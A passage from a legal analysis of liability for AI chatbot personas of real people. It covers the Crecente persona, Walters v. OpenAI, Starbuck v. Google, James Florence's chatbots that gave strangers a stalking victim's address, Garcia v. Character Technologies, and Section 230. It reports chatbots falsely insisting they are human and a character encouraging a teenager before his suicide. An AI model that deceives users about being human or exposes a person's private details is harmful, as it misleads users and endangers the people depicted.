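The rest of the chapter is much more favourable to the family. It prohibits unauthorised use "in any manner, including" on products and in advertising. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Texas*, a legal guide, reads the claim as limited to those two uses, but the word "including" suggests that others are prohibited too. The exceptions cover plays, books, films, broadcasts, news and single works of fine art. The Texas legislature wrote that list in 1987, and it does not include chatbots, though Character.AI could still raise a free-speech defence under the First Amendment.

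If the parents won, they would receive their actual losses or $2,500, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use, their legal fees and possibly punitive damages. The profits from 69 chats would be negligible, so the award of legal fees would matter most. Unlike California's statute, the chapter does not make a losing claimant pay the other side's fees. Character.AI could still cite *Cross* and blame the anonymous creator.

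### Privacy, reputation and distress

A living Texan could sue for **appropriation** of her name or likeness. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Misappropriation and Right of Publicity* explains that damages may include mental anguish, which is usually the harm a private person suffers. She would still have to show that someone took her identity to gain an advantage. That is harder to show if a stranger copied her out of spite, or if the platform would have earned as much from an invented character.

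**False light** fits a private person's injury better. It covers publicity that gives a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, and a sexual persona of a real woman could easily give that impression. California courts allow the claim, but the Texas Supreme Court rejected it in 1994, largely because it overlapped with defamation. The claim also generally belongs to the person misrepresented, so family members can't bring it after that person's death.

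The same is true of **defamation**. Texas courts have not let relatives sue over statements that "blacken the memory of the dead", although the state's libel statute mentions them. Jennifer's profile would have been a weak case even if she had lived, because calling someone a knowledgeable games journalist is not an insult.

That leaves **intentional infliction of emotional distress**, which Crecente could bring for his own suffering. He would have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused him severe distress. Few jurors would doubt the distress. The creator's state of mind is harder to prove, since the biography looks muddled rather than cruel. But the Daily Dot noticed that the profile picture matched images in news reports about Jennifer's death, so whoever chose it may well have known what had happened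 to her.

Character.AI has a better defence than the creator. Nothing suggests that anyone there knew about the persona before 2 October, and the company deleted it the same day. Its defence would be much weaker if the persona reappeared, because Jennifer's father had already asked the company in writing to block it. That request could therefore help him in a later lawsuit even if the company ignored it.

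### When the chatbot claims to be the real person

A defamation claim is more promising for a living private person. In the United States she usually has to prove only that the defendant was careless about the truth, whereas a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The companies usually respond that they warn users not to trust their chatbots.

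That answer worked in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in May 2025. A journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued and lost before trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing "actual facts". Riehl had seen repeated warnings about errors, knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, and worked out within 90 minutes that it had done so again. The court decided that a reasonable reader in his position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

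Walters also lost because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently and admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. For these reasons Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, concluded that the case was too weak to teach much. He also observed that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is no point in bringing any. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reported that Walters had made a similar point by comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who admits a story may not be true and then tells it anyway.

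In July 2026, a Delaware judge was less persuaded by warnings. The activist Robert Starbuck had sued Google over 22 statements by its AI tools, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. Google cited *Walters* and asked the court to dismiss the case, but Adams (2026) refused in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. The judge noted that the Georgia court had ruled only after seeing evidence of which warnings Riehl received, and that Delaware law does not require proof that anyone believed the statement. Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements appeared, and Adams accepted that the letters might help to show malice. The ruling does not decide who will win, because Starbuck's case only had to be possible at that stage.

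Suppose somebody makes a public persona of a dental receptionist, using her real name, photograph and home town. The persona flirts with a stranger, offers to meet him, and assures him that it is really her. The damaging falsehood is that she is propositioning men online. In *Walters*, ChatGPT itself warned Riehl about its limits during the conversation. Here, a banner on the page would label the character as AI, but the character itself would deny it.

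Personas do make such claims. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde persona on Character.AI replied that it was "quite human, I assure you". Nobody will believe that Wilde is alive, so a persona's claim to be human can't be enough to prove defamation. But a user could far more easily believe they were chatting with the receptionist than with Wilde or Taylor Swift. A private person with a weak publicity claim may therefore have a stronger defamation claim than a celebrity, at least if the user was a stranger with some reason to believe the persona. This reasoning doesn't apply if only the creator used the persona, because he knew it was fake.

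The receptionist could also offer one thing missing from Walters's case, which is evidence of what a careful company would do. A chatbot on another service, Nastia, told Phillips that it was "not quite human" and had no body. One reply doesn't establish an industry standard, but it suggests that a careful company could have its characters answer honestly when asked if they are human. She would still have to get past Section 230, which OpenAI's win didn't test.

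The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as the law allows. People with such claims may have to seek a share of the sale money instead of suing the buyer. The firm Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A court hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December. If the sale goes through, adult users will keep their characters, presumably including undiscovered personas of real people.

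### Blocking a name

If a company removes personas only when someone complains, it doesn't have to guess who is real or who consented, and harmless characters stay up. A ban on imitating the dead would also stop people who want personas of dead relatives to help them grieve. But removal on complaint depends on somebody finding the persona. Crecente's alert worked because Google had just indexed a page with his daughter's name on it, and it would have missed a persona that used only her photograph.

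Impersonation is easiest to prevent when the person is famous. Dupré reports in *Character.AI Restricts Minors from Interacting With Bots Based on Real People* that Character.AI has barred under-18s from chatting with personas of figures such as Elon Musk and Selena Gomez, so it can evidently recognise well-known names. It can't do the same for private people, because their names look just like invented ones. A user who types "Sarah Miller" may be copying a classmate or naming a fictional barista, and blocking the name would block both. A photograph is a better clue, but matching it to a private person would require a database of private people's faces, which would itself be a serious privacy problem.

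A block after a complaint avoids most of this. The family has supplied the name and the picture, and the company can refuse that combination in future without judging anyone else's chatbot. Few people are called Jennifer Crecente, so the block would rarely catch an innocent user, though a determined user could get around it. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* found that when Character.AI removed characters from popular films and books, "Harry Potter" disappeared but "Harold Putter" survived. A misspelt name with the same yearbook photograph would get past a list of names, so the company would have to block the image as well.

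The company could also ask anyone who uploads a photograph whether it shows a real person and whether that person agreed. Some users would lie, but a record of the lie would help a claimant prove that the creator acted knowingly. None of these measures works beyond the site that adopts it. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that users banned from the big platforms were moving to small, uncensored ones, many run by a single developer. One developer in Paris had built his in three weeks. A family in Crecente's position would have to find each of these sites and send it the same name and photograph.

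## The prosecution of James Florence for building chatbots of a woman he stalked

In July 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts sentenced James Florence Jr. to nine years in prison. Florence had harassed a university professor for almost seven years, and towards the end he made at least three chatbots of her. He was an IT professional who had worked for ten years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and held a "Secret" clearance. The FBI identified Florence by name, whereas Drew Crecente had only a username for whoever made the persona of his daughter.

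Florence met the professor through a mutual friend and went to parties at her house between 2015 and 2017, according to Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*. In late 2017 he posted a Craigslist advertisement for casual sex that appeared to come from her and included a photograph of her underwear. He later opened accounts in her name, posted fake nude pictures of her, and published her driver's licence, home address and passwords.

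In the *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, Florence admitted making chatbots of a woman he stalked, on two platforms, between about September 2023 and July 2024. He supplied her personal details himself. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform to Dox and Harass* quotes the FBI's list of them: her date of birth, address, job, education, hobbies and usual clothes, the names and jobs of her husband and one of her friends, and when her mother had died. If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

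Prosecutors also described sexually explicit conversations between the chatbots and strangers, but the agreed statement does not mention anyone coming to the woman's door. Strangers did send her dozens of distressing messages, and some threatened to show the fake pictures to her colleagues or students unless she produced sexual images. The statement attributes those threats to the pictures and personal details Florence had posted on a website for shaming women, not to the chatbots.

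The FBI arrested Florence on 11 September 2024, and prosecutors at first charged him with one count of cyberstalking. His devices led agents to six more victims. They included a relative, a former co-worker and a former partner, Plymouth Independent reported. Agents also found child sexual abuse images. In April 2025 he pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. He was sentenced to nine years in prison and ten years of supervision after his release, according to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). It is impossible to tell how much the chatbots added to his sentence. The child pornography count alone carried up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for each count of cyberstalking.

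### The federal cyberstalking law

Cyberstalking is an offence under section 2261A(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. *United States of America v. David Ackell* (Torruella, 2018), a decision of the federal appeals court that covers Massachusetts, divides the offence into four elements: intent, a course of conduct, the use of something like the mail or the internet, and an effect on the victim.

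The defendant must have intended to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. Torruella reads "harass" narrowly, as criminal harassment, so an intention to annoy isn't enough. Florence left plenty of evidence that he intended to harass the professor. He tagged her real Twitter account in posts about her underwear, which meant she would see them, and he urged strangers to humiliate her. The chatbots' instructions are also evidence, since it is hard to think of an innocent reason to give a sex chatbot a real woman's address.

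A course of conduct means two or more acts with a continuing purpose. The acts don't have to be crimes in themselves, so making a chatbot can count even though it is usually legal. Jurors don't have to agree on which two acts make up the course of conduct. Florence's campaign against the professor involved at least 30 accounts and 15 websites. Three chatbots of the same woman might be enough on their own, though no court seems to have decided that.

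The third element is easy to prove against any persona creator, because the statute covers "any interactive computer service".

Prosecutors can prove the last element by showing either that the conduct put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or that it caused, attempted to cause, or "would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress. They charged Florence under the second version, so they did not need to prove that the professor feared death or serious injury. They had evidence of actual distress anyway, including that his posts had driven her off Twitter. The "reasonably expected" wording could matter more if a victim never saw the persona, because conduct can be likely to distress someone who hasn't yet discovered it.

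None of these elements depends on who wrote the persona's words, although that question can decide a civil claim against a company. Florence's crime was typing in the professor's address and opening the chatbot to strangers. He would have been just as guilty whether he scripted the invitation to come over or the model generated it.

### Fake profiles and chatbots

Stalkers could do much of this without AI. Lynch (2014), in *United States of America v. Shawn Sayer*, describes Sayer, a man in Maine whose girlfriend left him in 2006. Two years later he began posting advertisements with pictures of her in lingerie, directions to her house and a list of sexual acts. Men came to her house for eight months. She changed her name and moved to Louisiana, where another stranger soon came to her door and called her by her new name. Sayer also posed as her in online chats with men and encouraged them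 to visit.

Sayer argued that the First Amendment protected his posts. The appeals court disagreed because the posts served only to carry out the crime. Sayer received a five-year sentence, the maximum, although the sentencing guidelines suggested roughly three to four years. One of the trial judge's reasons was that Sayer had used anonymous strangers, and his victim could not know how far they would go. That reason applies directly to a chatbot that gives out an address.

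Sayer had to conduct each of his chats himself, while Florence's chatbots could talk to any number of people without his attention. They may also have been harder for the professor to discover, because a chatbot may reveal an address only to someone who asks for it, while a fake profile shows the same text to everyone. On a site that lets creators hide their instructions, as Character.AI does, a victim could find the persona and still not know that it contained her address.

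A chatbot is probably less likely than a fake Craigslist advertisement to draw strangers to the professor's home. A man who answers the advertisement expects to meet a real woman, while a visitor to a chatbot site expects to talk to software and may assume that the address is fictional too. But a single user who looks up the address and finds that the professor lives there could still endanger her.

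Florence added the chatbots late in a stalking campaign that already included stolen underwear, hacked accounts and fake nudes. The chatbots appear in the agreed statement only in connection with the professor. Prosecutors would very likely have won a conviction without them.

### What his guilty plea leaves open

Florence's case shows that federal prosecutors will treat a persona as part of a stalking campaign, and that a defendant with a competent lawyer may decide not to fight the charges. Because he pleaded guilty, no judge had to rule on whether building a chatbot can amount to cyberstalking by itself, or on how free speech applies to a persona, so the case isn't a precedent in the way *Sayer* is.

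A free speech defense would be stronger if the victim were famous. In 2011 a federal judge in Maryland threw out a cyberstalking charge against a man who had anonymously attacked a Buddhist leader on Twitter and a blog, because the First Amendment protected his posts. Torruella and Lynch both discuss that ruling, but neither treats it as a reason to strike down the cyberstalking law. A user who built a cruel persona of a senator could still cite the ruling, at least if the persona mocked the senator's politics and did not send strangers to the senator's house.

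Florence was the only defendant, and neither platform nor any model provider appears to have been charged. 404 Media identified one of the platforms as CrushOn.ai, which promised "sexting chats" with "no restrictions" and ran partly on a modified, "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. The site's rules banned pictures of real people, including people the user might know personally. CrushOn.ai did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

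Section 230 would not have prevented a prosecution of the company, because it makes an exception for federal criminal law. The obstacle is intent, since a company that has never heard of the professor can't have meant to harass her. If she had complained and the company had ignored her, that would show indifference to her distress, but not an intent to cause it. The cyberstalking law is therefore of little use against a careless platform, though it is well suited to punishing a malicious creator.

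Yet Florence's conviction could not take his fake accounts offline, because the platforms controlled them. He had been in custody since September 2024, but in February 2025 the public could still see accounts he had made in the names of two other victims. Twitter had refused a request to remove one. When the judge sentenced him that July, many of the women were still receiving threats and harassment from people who had come across his posts.

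### State impersonation laws

Some states make it a crime to impersonate a person online, and a single act can be enough. Section 528.5 of California's Penal Code applies to anyone who "credibly" impersonates a real person on a website, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The penalty is up to a year in jail, and the victim can also sue. But an impersonation is credible only if someone would reasonably believe, or did reasonably believe, that the defendant was the person impersonated. A creator could argue that everyone on a chatbot site knows they are talking to software, though that defence would be weaker if the chatbot's messages claimed to come from the real person.

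Texas law requires less for a conviction. Section 33.07 of the state's Penal Code makes it a felony, punishable by two to ten years in prison, to use another person's "name or persona" to create a web page without consent and with intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. The offence does not require that anyone be deceived. An AI persona's public page would probably count as a web page. The law probably would not have helped the Crecente family, however, because the code defines an individual as a living human being.

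Both laws were written before anyone could make a talking persona in a few minutes, and both require a harmful purpose. The fan who made the flirtatious Ilse Marrow would presumably tell a jury that he adored her and meant no harm.

Florence's prosecution may still be the only one in which the charges involved a chatbot persona of the victim. Other recent cases involve AI-made pictures. WSB-TV's *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student* (2026) reports federal charges over fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nudes. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, makes it a crime to publish certain sexual deepfakes, but it covers images, not conversation. Civil suits by the person depicted against a persona's creator seem equally rare, partly because of practical difficulties.

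### The difficulty of pursuing creators

The victim first has to find out who the creator is. Florence used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, and foreign email services that ignore American legal requests. But he made at least one mistake. The FBI traced some of his Twitter accounts to a Google address with a recovery phone number, which AT&T connected to him. An agent also examined subscriber records for one of the chatbots and spoke to a chatbot administrator. A private claimant can't use search warrants, so she would usually have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the platform to hand over its records, and a small site may not have kept any.

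When such records exist, they can be strong evidence. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes another cyberstalking case, in which investigators obtained the prompts a suspect had allegedly typed into Grok. A persona's instructions could be even more useful, because they record in the creator's own words how he wanted the person to behave.

Finding the creator may not achieve much if he lives abroad. American prosecutors would need another government to arrest him and hand him over, which it might be reluctant to do over a chatbot, and a civil judgment would be difficult to enforce. Many creators are also teenagers or have little money. Florence had a professional career, but he agreed to forfeit the devices he used in his crimes and has no salary to pay damages from while he serves his nine-year sentence.

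The intent requirement excludes many more people than any of this. Most creators of celebrity personas are probably fans, and whoever made Jennifer Crecente's persona may not have thought about her family. Florence's phone contained screenshots from his Snapchat account of My AI, the chatbot Snapchat gives each user, and its appearance strikingly resembled the professor in one of her photographs. Prosecutors listed this among the evidence from his devices, not among the accounts he had used to harass her. If he had done nothing else, they would have struggled to prove that he meant to distress her, because she did not know the chatbot existed.

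## Garcia v. Character Technologies, Section 230 and user-made characters

A victim who can't find a persona's creator, or can't get any money from him, will usually turn to the companies. The most detailed American ruling on a company's responsibility for a chatbot character came in Garcia v. Character Technologies, a case about a chatbot based on a fictional queen.

In April 2023 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially a user-made chatbot of Daenerys Targaryen, and some of his conversations became sexual. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he withdrew from his family, gave up basketball and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character. In February 2024 he told the character he could come home to her right away. It encouraged him, and he took his own life moments later.

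Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, but not whoever had made the chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed one of Garcia's claims and allowed the rest to proceed.

At that stage, a judge must assume that the facts the claimant alleges are true. Garcia alleged that a custom character relies "primarily" on the company's own programming and training data, although its creator's instructions influence it. The experiments by Kieserman and colleagues partly support her, since the creator's instructions reached the model but did not fully determine its answers. If Ilse Marrow could prove the same about her persona, the company would be the main source of the flirting, although the fan would still have chosen Ilse.

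### The app as a product

Several of Garcia's claims relied on product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Character Technologies replied that its app was a service. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games.

Conway separated the app from its contents, as a Florida trial court had done after a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit someone. She accepted that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human habits, such as stuttering and saying "uhm".

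The person depicted could make similar objections, such as that the app accepts anyone's photograph without asking about consent, or that its characters claim to be human. It might not matter that she had never used the app, because the Florida Supreme Court extended strict liability to foreseeable bystanders in a decision Conway cites. But product liability mainly compensates people for physical injury and damaged property, so it would be more useful to a woman attacked by a stranger who got her address from a chatbot than to a singer humiliated by an AI persona of her.

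Conway also allowed the negligence claims to proceed, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. A company that invites users to upload a name and a face can foresee that some will upload a classmate's. But Conway was considering the danger to a user, and another judge might not extend her reasoning to people who don't use the product.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and the conduct must target the claimant or happen in her presence. Garcia did not know what her son was reading until after he died. A Florida parent in Drew Crecente's position would face the same objections.

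Garcia's deception claim survived, partly because she alleged that many characters "insist that they are real people". Kentucky's Attorney General made similar accusations in a January 2026 lawsuit against the company and its founders. *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) mentions celebrity personas and quotes the company's own statement that "Characters are good at pretending to be real". But both lawsuits seek to protect users, and a celebrity would have to show that the deception had harmed her too.

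### Chatbot output and free speech

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller once did for its customers when challenging a law against selling to young men. Asserting users' rights lets a platform seek free-speech protection without admitting that it wrote the words, an admission that would hurt it under Section 230.

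But Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining what the two had in common. Conway relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted that an algorithm can carry out a person's choice about which messages to exclude, but doubted that the same is true when a company leaves the judgment to a language model.

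*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory. That criticism is fair in one respect, since people read chatbot replies as language and get ideas from them. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that the First Amendment protects chatbot output and would defeat most injury claims unless the output met the strict legal test for incitement. Law professor Mary Anne Franks counters in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* that speech doesn't automatically get constitutional protection.

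Her answer is especially strong for claims by real people. The subject of a newspaper article can sue for defamation even though the article is speech. If courts accepted that a persona's replies were speech, Ilse could still sue for defamation, and a court would still apply California's transformative-use test to her publicity claim. If they ruled that the replies were not speech, Meta would lose its best defence of the celebrity bots, because the transformative-use test exists to protect expression.

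Judges are still hearing arguments about this defence. In October 2026, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported a dispute over it in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University.

### Google as a supplier

Google did not run Character.AI, so Garcia needed another way to hold it responsible. Character Technologies' two founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google declined to release, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021, and in 2023 Google began supplying their new company with cloud computing and specialised chips. In 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character Technologies' model, and it rehired both founders.

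Conway allowed Garcia to argue that Google had supplied a component. A component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the part into a product, and doing so made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published would not have been enough. A Google spokesman, quoted by the Free Speech Center, responded that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not made any component of the app.

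Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google's staff had researched the dangers of its models, which made it plausible that Google knew the app was defective. Routine services generally don't count as substantial help. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the Islamic State, which had used the site as anyone else could. Garcia alleged that Google, by contrast, had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

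Both theories could matter to Ilse if the site that hosts her persona rents its model from another company. A model provider that helps a companion site tune the model for explicit role-play would resemble Google in Garcia's account, but one that sells identical access to thousands of customers would be closer to Twitter.

CrushOn.ai, which hosted one of James Florence's chatbots, ran partly on a modified version of Meta's Llama. A claimant could therefore point to Meta's own model in the product, not just similar technology. But Meta offered Llama to the public, and somebody else produced the "uncensored" version. It would be difficult to show that Meta participated in building that version into the site, or that Llama was defective before it was modified. Aiding and abetting would be even harder to prove, since Meta is unlikely to have heard of the professor.

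### The settlement

None of these theories reached a jury. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports a January 2026 agreement "in principle" to settle. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the deal included both founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

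Conway's order therefore remains a trial judge's decision about unproven allegations. Other judges can adopt her reasoning but don't have to. No appeals court reviewed her treatment of the app as a product, her doubts that the chatbot's output is speech, or the claims against Google.

Future claimants may need a second defendant as much as Garcia did. Character Technologies owed more than $50 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney opened the bidding for its assets at $20 million, and another firm later won the auction with a higher offer, but the sale may still not raise enough to pay everyone the company owes.

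### The three elements of Section 230

Conway's order never mentions Section 230, although platforms normally raise it early in disputes over user-made content. Courts usually divide the defence into three elements. The defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information must come from "another information content provider".

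A persona site easily satisfies the first element.

The second depends on what the claimant says the company did wrong. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a man had posted fake profiles of his ex-girlfriend, Cecilia Barnes, with nude pictures and her work contact details, and strangers began turning up at her workplace. The Ninth Circuit held that she could not sue Yahoo for carelessly failing to remove the profiles, because deciding what to remove is a publisher's job. But a Yahoo executive had promised to deal with the profiles personally, and Barnes could sue over that promise. Crecente might have had a similar claim if an employee at Character.AI had promised him that nobody could use Jennifer's name again, but an automated reply with a case number is not a promise.

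Claimants also try to avoid this element by suing over a product's design. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let the parents of boys who died in a car crash sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. Matthew Herrick sued Grindr, a dating app, after his ex-boyfriend set up fake profiles of him there and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick argued that the app was defective because it had no good way to stop impersonators, but the federal appeals court in New York ruled against him in 2019, finding that his complaint was really about the profiles. A person depicted by a persona would probably lose for the same reason if her design claim was essentially that the company should have removed the persona.

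The third element matters most for chatbots. A party that is only partly responsible for a message still counts as its provider, so a platform and a user can both be providers of the same message, in which case the platform loses the defence for that message.

The leading decision on when a platform becomes a co-creator of its users' words, rather than just their host, concerns Roommates.com, a site for finding someone to share a home with. The site made every user answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children from fixed menus, and used the answers to match people. It also provided a blank box for comments. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit held that the site had helped develop the menu answers, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but had not helped develop the comments.

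The court's test was whether a site "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Correcting a user's spelling doesn't meet that test, but deleting "not" from a sentence saying that someone did not steal a painting would, because the site would have created the libel. Roommates.com still won in 2012, when the same court decided that housing discrimination law did not apply to choosing a roommate.

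### Ilse's description, picture and replies

The fan's one-line description of Ilse resembles a comment in the blank box, because the platform asked for a description and he decided what it said. If the description itself defamed her, Section 230 would very likely protect the platform but not the fan. The platform's position would be weaker if its software had written the line, as Meta's AI Studio could do with a tagline.

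The press photograph also came from the fan, so the platform may well be immune for displaying it, unless Ilse can use the intellectual-property exception. The same is true of a deepfake that a user makes elsewhere and uploads. Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes* reports that Judge John Mendez ruled against a state requirement to remove users' election deepfakes because it violated Section 230. A picture that the platform's model generates during a chat is different because no user supplied it in finished form.

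The persona's replies are the hardest part, and the outcome may depend on which claim Ilse brings. For defamation, the illegality would be a damaging falsehood, such as a message in which "Ilse" propositions a stranger. The fan asked for flirting and the stranger encouraged it, but the model wrote the statement, so the company seems to have contributed materially. For a publicity claim, the illegality is using her identity without consent. The fan did that when he typed her name, and the company could argue that its model only continued that use. Ilse would answer that the company used her identity again each time its model wrote as her or drew her face.

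A court might therefore find the platform immune from her publicity claim but not from her defamation claim, even though both concern the same conversation.

### Arguments over generated replies

In 2003, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a dating site where an unknown user had posted a fake profile of the actress Christianne Carafano. The user had uploaded her pictures and chosen from menus an answer saying that she wanted a one-night stand. The court reasoned that the user had selected the content, even though the site had written the options. A defender of immunity could argue that the same reasoning applies to AI personas, because a persona's creator also chooses whom to imitate and how the persona should behave.

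Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, extend this reasoning to generative AI. They argue that its output depends on what the user types and that the tool works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. On this view, a company helps produce the output but doesn't contribute to what makes it illegal. Their argument has practical force because a company can't read every conversation beforehand, and the threat of lawsuits might lead it to ban harmless impressions and satire.

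The best argument against immunity is the wording of Section 230, which covers information that *another* provider supplied. The exact sentence in which Ilse invites a stranger to her hotel did not exist until the company's model wrote it. Reason, a libertarian magazine usually sympathetic to Section 230, accepts that a chatbot is the speaker of its own output. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, also argues against immunity, though her firm represents Robert Starbuck in his lawsuit against Google. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI-written poetry and polemics would fall outside the law's protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

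The argument from the wording is stronger. Carafano's impersonator chose each answer from a list, and the site displayed his choices. Ilse's fan may never see the conversations his persona has with strangers, and he could not have predicted their wording. If the tool is neutral, the company may not be to blame, but Section 230 depends on whether the company was partly responsible for creating the content, not on whether it is to blame.

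The most useful ruling so far is *Bouck v. Meta*, which Judge Richard Seeborg decided in San Francisco in March 2026. Investors who lost money after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram alleged that Meta's AI had generated some of the text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his conclusion that the scammers had inspired the language but "that language is still the creation of Meta". An earlier decision from the same court, *Forrest v. Meta*, came close to the same conclusion about tools that optimised the appearance of scam advertisements.

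On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned similar scams. The scammers had used the claimants' likenesses in advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing investments. The claimants accused Meta of spreading the advertisements with its algorithms, not of writing them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had chosen to use the likenesses and make the false claims.

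The two decisions are a reasonable guide to how a California federal judge might divide Ilse's case. She would be more likely to succeed if she complained about what the model wrote or drew, as the investors in *Bouck* did, than if she complained that the platform had put a fan's persona on its trending page.

Seeborg also addressed whether a company knows what its software has reviewed. The same question could arise over Meta's checks on public personas. Meta said no human had looked at the advertisements. Seeborg called that response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software to check them. The post on Goldman's blog criticizes his reasoning as superficial, and another judge might want evidence of what the software detected.

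*Bouck* is limited because it concerned advertisements and was decided before anyone had proved how much Meta's AI had written. In June, Seeborg dismissed the case for a different reason. The investors had answered Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements. He held that if Meta had done so, the lawsuit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law.

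The other rulings don't settle the matter either. Crowell's law-firm survey, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a court held that a site keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts, but moderating posts is very different from writing them. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams relied on ordinary defamation precedents in Starbuck's case against Google. A court in Munich has treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own content, according to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, but it was not applying Section 230.

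No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies. An expert told Fortune (2025) that it "almost certainly" does not. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a law to say so explicitly, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. The failed bill is weak evidence about what Section 230 already covers, since a bill can be meant to clarify existing law as well as to change it.

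Since the Ninth Circuit's August decision in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a platform sued in California can't appeal immediately when a judge refuses it Section 230 protection. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) condemns the decision, arguing that much of the law's value to websites was that it ended weak lawsuits before they became expensive. The ruling will probably encourage more companies to settle, as Google and Character Technologies did, which would leave fewer cases for appeals courts to decide.

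### The same persona in Philadelphia and Los Angeles

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the right of publicity counts as intellectual property. If it does, the platform has no Section 230 defence to a right of publicity claim, so Ilse doesn't have to show who wrote anything.

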